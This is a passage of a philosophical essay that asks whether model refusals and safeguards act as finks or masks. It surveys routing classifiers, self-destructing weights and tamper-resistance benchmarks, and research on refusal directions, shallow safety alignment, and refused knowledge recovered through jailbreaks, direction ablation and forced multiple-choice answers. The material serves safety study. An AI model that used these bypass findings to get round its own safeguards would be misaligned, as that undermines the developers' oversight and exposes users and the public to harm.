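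The condition that the object keeps B until t′ deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass would lose B if someone hit it, but if someone hit it and it kept B, it would break. These claims are consistent because the second is about a more remote possibility than the first. The time t′ must be late enough for B to finish helping to cause the response.

Lewis rejects the simpler repair of supposing that the glass's whole intrinsic character stays the same, because a glass that did not bend or vibrate at all could not break. Similarly, a language model computes temporary internal numbers, called *activations*, as it reads and writes, and if these never changed it could not answer anything. So the basis of its capability has to stay in place, but the rest of its internal state has to be free to change.

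Lewis requires B and the stimulus together to be an "x-complete cause" of the response, which means they must include everything that the thing's own intrinsic properties contribute to it, but not necessarily outside causes. This rules out properties that supply only part of the intrinsic contribution. Suppose a glass needs two properties, B and B′, to break, and it has only B. A blow would instantly give it B′, and it would then break. B would be one of the causes, but the glass was not fragile before the blow.

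### Why the timing works

Lewis's circuit breaker works because electrocution takes time. Other dispositions also take effect gradually, for example as tiny cracks or annoyance build up, and the process stops if the basis disappears partway. Lewis adds that the disposition to *begin* the process is not finkish, because the process has already begun when the fink acts.

Removing a disposition after the stimulus can prevent the outcome only if the disposition is still needed during the delay between them. Bird points out that a stimulus might instead settle the outcome at once, even if the outcome came later.

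A language model's answer meets both conditions, because each token requires another computation with the weights. If an answer needs 600 tokens and the system disconnects the weights after 200, the model cannot produce the other 400. That is soon enough to prevent a complete set of instructions, but too late to prevent a dangerous sentence among the first 200 tokens.

### An ordinary refusal is not a fink

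Suppose a user sends a hazardous request to a model with no filter or router around it, and the model declines. Taking the weights as the bearer, we can apply Lewis's analysis in three steps:

1. If the weights have a basis B for giving a useful answer, B is some feature of those weights.
2. Reading the request changes the activations but leaves the weights exactly as they were.
3. The request therefore does not remove B, and the refusal is not the work of a fink.

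This doesn't show that the model has B. Either the weights never had it, or they have it and something else prevents the answer. Lewis's analysis can't settle which, because it was designed to handle finks. A refusing model keeps all its properties and still doesn't answer, so the analysis, read literally, implies that it lacks the disposition. Bird's poison raises the same problem, since it also keeps its basis. Anyone who thinks a refusing model could have helped has to say that its capability is masked.

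The argument assumes that the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. One safeguard in 2026 may have been an exception. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes the original system card for Fable 5 on requests about building advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer these, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The card listed three possible methods:

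- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, so it raises the same questions as a system prompt.
- *Steering vectors* are patterns of numbers that a developer adds to the activations. They leave the weights alone, so they are closer to a mask.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* adjusts a small number of weights, often extra ones attached to the model. If the system attached them only when it flagged a request, the running model would lose part of its capability because of the request. That would be a fink in the strict sense, although the original weights would survive in storage.

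Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. The affected requests now go to a weaker model, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology do.

### Routing, lost tools and interrupted answers

Safeguards of other kinds can withdraw a capability without touching the weights, and one experimental kind makes the weights themselves fail. They differ in what has the capability and in what triggers its loss:

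| Safeguard | Bearer | Stimulus | What the bearer loses | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to a weaker model | The deployed system | A hazardous request | Its connection to the stronger model | Before or during the answer |
| Cutting tool access | The model together with its tools | A hazardous request | The tool | Before or during the task |
| Stopping an answer partway | The user's session | A hazardous request | Further use of the weights | During the answer |
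| Self-destructing weights | The weights | Harmful fine-tuning | General competence | During the fine-tuning |

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check everything the model reads, including the request, files and search results. Flagged requests about biology and chemistry currently go to Claude Opus 5, while flagged requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

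Fable 5's weights lose nothing when this happens. The deployed system, which includes the weights, the classifiers and the software connecting them, is a better candidate for a finkish disposition. The request causes the system to lose its working connection to Fable 5. If it had kept the connection, the user would have received Fable 5's answer, assuming the weights would not have refused. On Lewis's analysis, the system therefore had a finkish disposition to give that answer.

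This result is slightly odd, because a system with a perfect output filter lacks the disposition altogether, yet neither system would ever give the user the stronger model's answer. Lewis considers a critic who would say the routed system has only a compound disposition, with something like the capability embedded in a tendency to lose it. He disagrees, but admits such cases are less convincing than the sorcerer's glass, where the protection comes from outside. The critic's view is more attractive for a product whose maker designed the models and the router to work together. The dispute is only about the product, since Fable 5's weights keep the capability either way.

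A user whose request is moved from Fable 5 to another model often still gets a good answer. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, instantly replaces the basis of its fragility with a different one. The glass breaks, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, if a harmless toxicology question goes to Opus 5, the system can answer it throughout, first because of Fable 5 and then because of Opus 5. The system loses only what Fable 5 can do and Opus 5 can't, but that can be a lot, because Anthropic chose Opus 5 for these requests on the grounds that it is less able to help a malicious user. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 when its classifiers were on.

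Cutting off tool access works in much the same way. Imagine an AI agent that can run programs on a computer until the developer's software detects a likely attack and revokes its access. The model and its tools together could have carried out the attack, but now they can't. The model's weights haven't changed, just as the metal of Martin's wire doesn't change when the electro-fink disconnects it from the generator.

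A classifier can also step in after the answer has begun. Under the billing rule on Anthropic's help page, the user pays for the tokens that Fable 5 produced before the block. Such a classifier masks the capability of the weights, because it leaves the basis of that capability intact. It resembles Lewis's circuit breaker, but interrupting a process does not make something a fink. The support inside Johnston's packed cup also stops a process that has already started, and it is a mask because the cup keeps its weak bonds. The classifier is a fink only for the session, and only if the session loses its connection to the weights.

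Some interruptions don't do even that. According to OpenAI, some requests to its GPT-5.6 models lead to an extra safety check, which can delay the response. If the response passes, it continues. Otherwise the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. The system may offer a retry on a less capable model, but it doesn't switch models by itself, so the check is only a mask.

### Weights that fail under fine-tuning

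Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so the developer can't keep a router or filter around it. Some researchers have tried to build protection into the weights instead. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) set out the goal of "task blocking", or making a model hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks, and tested an early method on a language model.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a method called SEAM that aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on the training examples. The *gradient* shows how that error would change as each weight changes, and each step goes in the opposite direction. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient for harmless ones. A small step of size η on the harmful examples changes the error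 on the harmless ones by roughly

> −η (*g*ₕ · *g*ᵦ)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. The product in brackets is then negative and the whole expression is positive, so each step toward better harmful answers increases the model's error on ordinary tasks. Other parts of the training teach the model to refuse and increase the number of steps that harmful fine-tuning needs. When Wang and colleagues left out the part that opposes the gradients, attacks no longer damaged the model's general performance.

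The main tests of SEAM used Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open-weight model. Before any attack, the protected version averaged 50.8 percent on four general tests, compared with 51.6 percent for the original, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. After the most intense harmful fine-tuning, the protected version's average fell below 30 percent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

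Gentler attacks were harder to stop. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the protection on some categories of harmful content and attacked with others. The mildest attack raised the protected model's harmfulness score to 11.7 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for the unprotected model, and left the protected model's general score at 49.7 percent. The attack narrowly succeeded by the standard they use elsewhere, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent and its general score exceeds 30 percent. They have not established how well SEAM works on very large models or against attacks designed specifically to get around it.

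Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such defenses more broadly in *TamperBench*. They applied seven of them to each of three models, then tried to undo the protection. None of the seven reliably withstood full-strength attacks, though some did better against a weaker one. The seven included SDD, another method meant to degrade a model under harmful fine-tuning, but not SEAM. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced a model's score on a general test by at most 10 percent. On two of the models, SDD left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the score without a defense. A method called TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

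The limit on lost performance matters because fine-tuning can also severely degrade an undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues pursued harmful answers regardless of lost performance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to help but be able to do little, and this loss of ability is not evidence of a built-in fink. Poor performance before an attack is not evidence of one either. The version of TAR released by its developers scored only about 0.18 on the general test before anyone tampered with it, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but much of it was a real loss of ability that came before the stimulus.

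If SEAM works as intended, it makes the weights finkish in how they respond to fine-tuning, but not in how they respond to requests. An unprotected model is disposed to become a competent assistant for harmful tasks when someone fine-tunes it for them. A protected model starts with the competence this would require but loses it during the fine-tuning. Lewis allows one thing to have opposed dispositions like these, where one property would produce the response and another would remove that property. Requests alone don't trigger the loss. If the model refuses them, its weights stay the same, and the earlier argument about ordinary refusals applies.

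### Predicting the next request

A mask blocks one answer but leaves the capability in place for the next request, whereas a fink removes the capability until something restores it. This matters for Fable 5, where a conversation that has switched to Opus stays there until the user switches back. Suppose someone asks a flagged question about a virus and then 20 harmless questions about programming. Opus answers all 20, although no classifier would have flagged them. An evaluator who overlooked the switch would be measuring Opus instead of Fable 5.

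Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request and try Fable 5 again. With this setting, the same classifier behaves more like a mask, because the session stays connected to Fable 5. Even with switching on, a user can return to Fable 5, but the original request may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation.

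A lasting effect does not prove that a safeguard is a fink. According to OpenAI's help page, if an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may run extra checks for a while on every request the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The models themselves do not change, so the extra checks are a mask applied to more requests.

With self-destructing weights, the damage can last much longer. Wang and colleagues found a ruined model extremely hard to restore, so it will probably answer the next request poorly, whatever the topic. But someone who kept another copy of the original weights can start again with a different attack, which is not possible with a broken glass. Each failed attempt uses up a copy and some computing time, but the fink doesn't prevent the next attempt.

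An ordinary refusal has even less lasting effect. If the user opens a new conversation, the same weights process the next request, and the result can differ only because of the request's wording or chance. If the user continues the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the input and may make another refusal more likely, but this effect ends when the user starts a new conversation.

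## What refusal training changes inside a model

An ordinary refusal does not change a model's weights, which stay fixed while it processes a request. But refusal training changed those weights earlier, and it might have damaged whatever the model would need in order to help. Calling the refusal a mask assumes there was no such damage, because a mask leaves the causal basis in place. Researchers can partly test this assumption by looking inside models, and Harding and Sharadin allow such evidence to count for or against a claim about ability.

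Bird's irascible man, who believes that anger is a sin, presents an onlooker with the same problem. Someone insults him and he says nothing. He may be holding his temper, he may have a milder temper than he used to, or he may have lost it altogether. Bird admits that such cases can be hard to classify. For a language model, there are three corresponding hypotheses:

- *Blocking*: the basis of the capability is intact, and training added a process that stops it from producing an answer.
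- *Alteration*: the basis survives in a changed form, so the model would answer differently or less well even if it did not refuse.
- *Removal*: training destroyed the basis, and there is nothing left for the refusal to hide.

They predict different things:

| Hypothesis | Inside the model | In behavior when the refusal is out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The refused knowledge looks as it did before refusal training, and something separable from it produces the refusal | Answers as good as before refusal training |
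| Alteration | The knowledge has shifted or weakened, or the refusal is entangled with other abilities | Answers return, but worse or different |
| Removal | No more trace of the knowledge than in a model that never learned it | Errors and guesses |

Different hypotheses may be true of different subjects. For example, training could leave a model's capability in chemistry intact but damage its capability in virology. If a model answers badly once it stops refusing, that is weak evidence that training removed the capability, because the method used to stop the refusals may have damaged the model.

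### A wrapper around a known skill

Nobody knows exactly what the basis of a capability looks like in a commercial model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying very small models whose skills they had chosen. They trained one model to count how often certain letters, such as *a*, occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one.

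After gentle fine-tuning, the model no longer reported the number of *a*s, but the researchers could still recover it with a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the individual units of the network, was enough to restore the old skill. Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". This is a very clear case of blocking because they knew what the original skill was and could see that it was still running.

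The result depended on the size of each change to the weights during fine-tuning. In the milder version, each change was about a hundredth of the usual size in the original training. With changes ten times larger, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation, and the probe did worse in some conditions. The same method can therefore either add a wrapper around the existing computation or alter the computation itself.

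They also took small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and compared them with a model that had never seen stories with twists. At the gentler setting, none of the three training recipes removed a meaningful amount of the internal information about twists, and the stronger setting removed only somewhat more. The fine-tuned models also relearned twists faster than the comparison model learned them. Omitting twists is closer to refusal than counting letters is, but these models learned to omit them from every story, whereas a model trained to refuse must decline some requests and answer others.

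### One refusal feature, or several

A model computes its answer in a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, from the layer before and produces a new list. A *direction* is a pattern in which these numbers rise and fall together, and it often corresponds to a concept or behavior.

In 2024, researchers studying 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, found a single direction in the models' internal activity that seemed to control refusal. Removing it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse even harmless ones, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues recount in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). The blocking hypothesis predicts this sort of separable feature. If the models had refused because they lacked the knowledge to answer, suppressing one pattern of activity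 could not have supplied it.

Removing the direction also did little harm to most other abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) mentions one exception, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Removing the direction lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 52.8 to 48.7, but removing a direction found with the paper's more precise method lowered it only to 51.0. Across seven models, the more precise directions reduced this side effect by 40 percent on average. Some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from measuring the refusal direction imprecisely.

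They also found that the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they studied have several refusal directions that work independently, meaning that interfering with one leaves the others unaffected. The models also have whole regions of activation space, which they call "cones", in which every direction controls refusal. A model may therefore have several overlapping blockers. If it still refuses after a researcher has disabled one, another may be responsible, so the remaining refusals are poor evidence that the model cannot answer.

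Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some of the requests were harmful. Others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model could not do, or assumed that it had a human body. The researchers measured how alike the directions for different kinds of refusal were by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Refusals based on safety or content policy tended to group together, separately from those based on missing information or abilities.

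However, strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Refusals based on a rule may therefore have partly different internal causes from refusals based on a limitation. This is not a reliable guide to a model's true limits, though, because models also learn from training when to say that they are unable to do something.

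More aggressive training can reorganize a model's refusal directions. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, where they studied R2D2, which trains a model against attacks that change during training. They also found a trade-off between resistance to attack and usefulness, and they point out that a model can look robust because it refuses any prompt with risky vocabulary. Their findings describe a change in refusal and leave open whether the knowledge behind it changed too.

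### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their *base models*, which have learned from a large body of text but have had no further training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

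To find out how much these openings achieve by themselves, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with a refusal and let the models continue. Without a refusal opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, according to an AI judge. When its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent. The base models had already learned that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to provide what was requested.

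This experiment did not change the weights, so whatever basis the base models had for harmful answers was certainly intact. A few words were enough to hide it almost completely. This shows how little a blocker needs to do, but it does not show that safety training works the same way.

To test that, they measured how much the two versions of each model disagree about the next token. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *w*, and *q*(*w*) the probability that the base model gives to it. The measure, called the *KL divergence*, is

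> D = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives them 90 and 10 percent and the base model gives them 10 and 90 percent, D is about 1.76. If the trained model gives 50 and 50 percent and the base model 60 and 40 percent, D is only about 0.02.

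Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence at each position in a set of harmful answers and found that it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. In tests where the safety-trained models did not open with a refusal, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

This is hard to reconcile with removal. If training had destroyed the knowledge, the two versions should differ most in the body of the answer, where the knowledge is needed. The evidence is also better than most because it compares a model with its own earlier state. But at each position, the model only has to predict the next token of an answer that someone else has written, and a model that can do this might still be unable to compose a correct answer from the beginning.

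Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals do not normally start to help and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers are scored, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so it is almost never penalized for one. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, the difference between the two versions extended further into the answer.

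*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that the depth depends on the training recipe. The paper measured how strongly two recipes suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with one that trains in stages. Stronger suppression in the body of the answer could mean that a blocker acts on every token or that training damaged the knowledge, and measuring output probabilities cannot distinguish the two.

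### Recognizing harm and refusing

To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model needs some internal way of telling them apart. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this internal distinction is the same thing as the refusal. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the instruction.

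The most informative cases were those in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those of accepted harmless requests. The representation at the first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the one at the second seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

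In a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues consider the objection that the second position may also represent harm, and that the model has simply misjudged these requests. To test this, they asked models whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the models normally said no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction generally did not. They also found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and describes a training method that ties them together.

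Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harm. Some jailbreaks also reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. So a model can stop refusing requests that it still represents as harmful.

This is good evidence that refusal is a distinct process, but not much evidence either way about whether the model has the capability it refuses to use. A person can recognize that a question about nerve agents is dangerous without knowing any chemistry. The same caution applies to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which found that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, and are much clearer at certain formatting tokens than in the words of the answer. So a model that has stopped refusing may still represent its answer as harmful, whether or not the answer is any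 good.

### Looking for the refused knowledge

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three open models for figures that the models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country's people. They wanted to find out whether a stable figure lay behind the refusal. Many of these figures have no sound factual basis, but the test did not depend on their accuracy.

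The researchers used jailbreaks to get IQ figures for countries from the models. Separately, they recorded each model's activations as it read a neutral sentence that named the country but didn't mention IQ. A linear probe could predict the jailbroken answers from these activations. Some correlations were above 0.8 in each of the three models (1 would be a perfect match). Most were around 0.7 for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, and the two smaller models generally did worse.

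The more telling test used base models, which had not learned to refuse. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on a base model and applied them to its further-trained version, where in many cases they worked about as well as probes trained directly on that version. If the further training had thoroughly rearranged this information, the base-model probes should have failed. They did often fail for political figures and invented names, but probes trained directly on the later model tended to do badly there too, so there may have been no stable value to find.

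Some of the jailbroken answers may also have been partly improvised, since probes usually predicted them better from activations during the jailbreak than from activations during the neutral sentence. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested only numerical attributes, and even a perfectly preserved figure is much simpler than the ability to carry out a hazardous procedure.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing hazardous knowledge in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also rewrote the questions as open ones, without the options. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10 percent of the open questions, and Qwen3 8B about 1 percent. Both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

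The researchers then grouped the questions by how often each model had refused the open-ended version. Multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same in every group. In several subject areas, the models did at least as well on the questions they usually refused as on those they never refused. If refusal training had removed knowledge, accuracy should have been lowest on the questions the models refused most often.

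The internal measurements explain why the format mattered so much. With open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about the eleventh layer of Llama. With multiple choice, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never developed. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the activations had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the similarity for the same questions was below 0.04, close to the value for harmless text. Removing the refusal direction hardly affected which letter the model chose, which suggests that the direction contains no information about the answer.

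Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled ten of the components that help Llama choose a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. Choosing an answer and refusing therefore seem to compete in Llama, but in Qwen the refusal did not come back.

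These results are strong evidence that refusal training did not completely remove the capability, but it may still have altered it. Recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The results also include no comparison with the same models before refusal training, so they could not reveal a small loss across all the questions.

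Broader evidence suggests that further training leaves most of a model's concepts in place. Researchers use tools called *sparse autoencoders* to break activations down into simpler features. Marks, Lindsey and Olah report in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that an autoencoder trained on a base model typically still works well on that model after further training. They argue that further training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that a base model can simulate. This is only indirect support for blocking, because a model could keep all its concepts and still lose particular facts or skills.

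### Biting one's tongue

Bird says the irascible man uses an antidote if he bites his tongue, and a fink if he takes the drug that makes him placid. In most of the findings, refusal looks like biting his tongue, because researchers can turn it up or down while leaving most other abilities alone, and the refused knowledge often remains readable. The models in Qi and colleagues' experiments resemble a man who can stop himself before his first angry word but tends to carry on once he has started shouting. Training that also suppresses later tokens may make a model more like a man who can stop mid-sentence.

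None of the findings matches the case of the drug, because a request does not change the model's weights. It does change the activations, much as the drug changes the man's brain chemistry. But the basis of a disposition has to be present before the stimulus, and the activations for a request do not exist until the model starts to process it. Redirecting those activations therefore interferes with the path from the request to the answer, as an antidote does.

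If refusal training had removed the basis, that would not be a fink either. It would be as if a doctor had cured the man of his temper a year ago, so that when someone insults him today, he has no anger to suppress and no disposition for a drug to take away. If training had altered the basis instead, it would be like a treatment that left him irritable but no longer explosive. Jain and colleagues' stronger fine-tuning is the closest match for alteration, since it changed the original computation in some of their small models. Lan and colleagues' result is more about how a model refuses than about how much of the basis remains.

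Even if the blocker is called an antidote, it may or may not also be a mask in Johnston's stricter sense, which requires a mask to be outside the object whose disposition it masks.

### Small models, probes and the location of the basis

Nearly all these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, because researchers need access to the weights and smaller models are cheaper to study. Even among these models, the competition between answering and refusing was clear in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but Epifantsev and colleagues turned this off. When a model reasons first, its opening tokens are part of the reasoning, so a finding about the first few tokens of an answer may not apply.

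Probes also cannot show that a model uses the information they find in its activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman tried to address this by having models compare pairs, such as two occupations, and checking whether the rankings from these comparisons matched the probe's predictions. The correlation was above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, but this does not show that the information caused the choices. Experiments that change the activations give better evidence about causes, but they can put a model into a state that would never occur in normal use.

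It is also unclear whether a complex capability has a basis that anyone could locate. Jain and colleagues could find the part of a small model that counted letters, but helping with a weapon would draw on chemistry, planning and writing clear instructions. The weights behind these skills may be spread across the whole network and also serve many harmless purposes. Lewis's analysis allows for this, since the basis only has to be an intrinsic property of the thing, and a property of all the weights together would qualify.

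But if the basis is spread so widely, almost any training will change it slightly, and the difference between blocking and alteration becomes a matter of degree. Training could even replace one basis with another that supports the same capability, just as one source of fragility replaces another in Lewis's glass. Internal measurements would then show a large change, although the model could still do everything it could before.

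## Whether a mask can be part of the thing it masks

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so whatever makes the trained model refuse is part of the model. Johnston requires a mask to be extrinsic, as an output filter is, so it is hard to call the trained refusal a mask, at least if we attribute the capability to the model as a whole.

The argument that a filtered model keeps its capability doesn't help here either, because it relied on two copies of the same weights, one behind a filter and one without. The nearest thing to an unblocked copy of a refusing model is its *helpful-only* sibling, a version that the developer trained to follow instructions but didn't train to refuse. The siblings have different weights, so one could have a disposition that the other lacks. If the helpful-only model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, we still need a further argument to show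 that the refusing model has the same capability and that something inside it blocks it.

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether a fink or a mask can be intrinsic to the thing whose disposition it interferes with. They usually treat the two together, since most of the arguments apply to both. For an ordinary refusal, only masks are relevant, because the model's weights don't change when it processes a request.

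### Enchanted glass and lactose intolerance

Handfield and Bird imagine a more cautious version of Lewis's sorcerer, who enchants the glass in advance. The enchantment gives the glass a property of its own that would destroy its brittle structure if anything struck it. They think this glass is not fragile, even though it still has the brittle structure.

Handfield and Bird's example of an antidote is lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, so Joon is lactose intolerant. Joon sometimes stirs lactase into a milky drink and feels no discomfort, but is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, which breaks down lactose in the same way, yet nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant and carries a natural antidote. They conclude that a thing with an intrinsic fink or antidote to a disposition does not have that disposition.

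A filtered model is like Joon, and a model with refusal training is like Jim. On this view, the refusing model lacks the disposition to help with a nerve agent, even if training left all its knowledge of chemistry intact. It also lacks the capacity to help, on the same view. Handfield and Bird grant that ascribing a capacity is a weaker claim than ascribing a disposition, since a person can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke, but they think intrinsic and lasting blockers rule out capacities too.

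Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, is less sure about Jim. The lactase is outside the milk, so anyone who accepts that a poison keeps its disposition when an ordinary antidote is present should say that the milk is disposed to poison Jim. It would then be odd if Jim were not also disposed to be poisoned by the milk.

Handfield explains why an internal blocker might remove a disposition when an external one doesn't. On this account, calling a thing fragile means that its overall intrinsic state would cause it to break if struck in suitable conditions. An enchantment in the glass is part of that state, and a sorcerer standing nearby is not. Handfield also discusses two tests that Sungho Choi thinks we use when we ascribe dispositions. A glass passes the *conditional test* for fragility if it would break when struck, as in the simple conditional analysis.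 It passes the *nomic duplicate test* if a perfect duplicate, under the same laws of nature, could clearly be fragile. The glass with a sorcerer beside it fails the first test but passes the second, since identical glasses with no sorcerer nearby are clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, because every duplicate of it is enchanted too. A refusing model also seems to fail both when someone asks it directly for hazardous help, since every copy of its weights refuses as well.

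Handfield contrasts dispositions with properties such as being triangular. Choi imagines a triangular object whose material makes it turn rectangular as soon as anyone counts its corners. The object is triangular until then, because being triangular depends only on its shape and not on its other properties. Someone who rejects intrinsic masks could describe a refusing model in a similar way. Containing accurate information about nerve agents could be like being triangular, a fact about one aspect of the weights that remains true whatever else training adds. Being disposed to share the information would be like being fragile. The model could then have the knowledge without the disposition to share it, and nothing would be masked.

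### The strong man and the dropped ball

Randolph Clarke thinks that interferers can be internal. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, recounts two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man acquires a property that drains his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. He would never manage to lift one, but Clarke thinks he is strong until he touches it. In the other, Clarke was eight or nine and playing American football. He got clear of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball on the way. He had the ability to carry the ball all the way and also a tendency to drop it while running, and on that occasion the tendency masked the ability.

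Michael Fara, who also defends internal interferers, gives the example of a person who gets a stomach ache from eating lemons but prevents it by drinking milk first. Fara thinks the person still has the disposition while the milk is there, but would lose it after an operation that permanently improved their digestion. Handfield and Bird doubt that the milk is intrinsic to the person, since something can be inside a thing without being intrinsic to it, as an occupant is inside an office. But they are willing to accept the example and weaken their claim slightly, to say that a thing cannot have a disposition together with an intrinsic fink or mask that is *relatively permanent*.

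This concession does not cover the refusing model. Every copy of the weights includes the effects of refusal training, so those effects are not merely inside the model the way milk is inside a stomach. They are also about as permanent as anything in a model can be, since they last across conversations until someone changes the weights. Later fine-tuning can undo them, but a surgeon might be able to reverse Fara's operation too, and its effects would still not be temporary in the way that the milk is. The refusing model therefore lacks the disposition to help under Fara's rule, as it does under Handfield and Bird's.

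Other examples of internal masks are also temporary. Turyn mentions alcohol intoxication, an intrinsic state that interferes with some of a person's capacities. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn 2026) describes Zander, who snaps at someone because stress over his work masks his ability to judge what to say. Handfield and Bird could accept both cases and still reject a permanent mask built in by training.

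Anthony Everett and Lauren Ashwell have also defended internal interferers. According to Tugby, Ashwell worries that denying them seems to make built-in safeguards pointless. If a refusing model is not disposed to help with weapons, it is hard to see what the refusal is for. Tugby admits that opponents can answer that an object needs the safeguard because it would *gain* the dangerous disposition without it.

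*Finkish Dispositions* supports internal finks with a different argument. On Lewis's analysis, a glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if one of its own properties would remove the basis of its fragility. Lewis calls this surprising but unobjectionable, though he admits that such a glass may not be the best example for convincing a doubter. The argument does not apply directly to an ordinary refusal, which does not involve a fink. But one can borrow the idea that a single thing may contain bases for two opposite responses. A refusing model would then be disposed both to help and to refuse.

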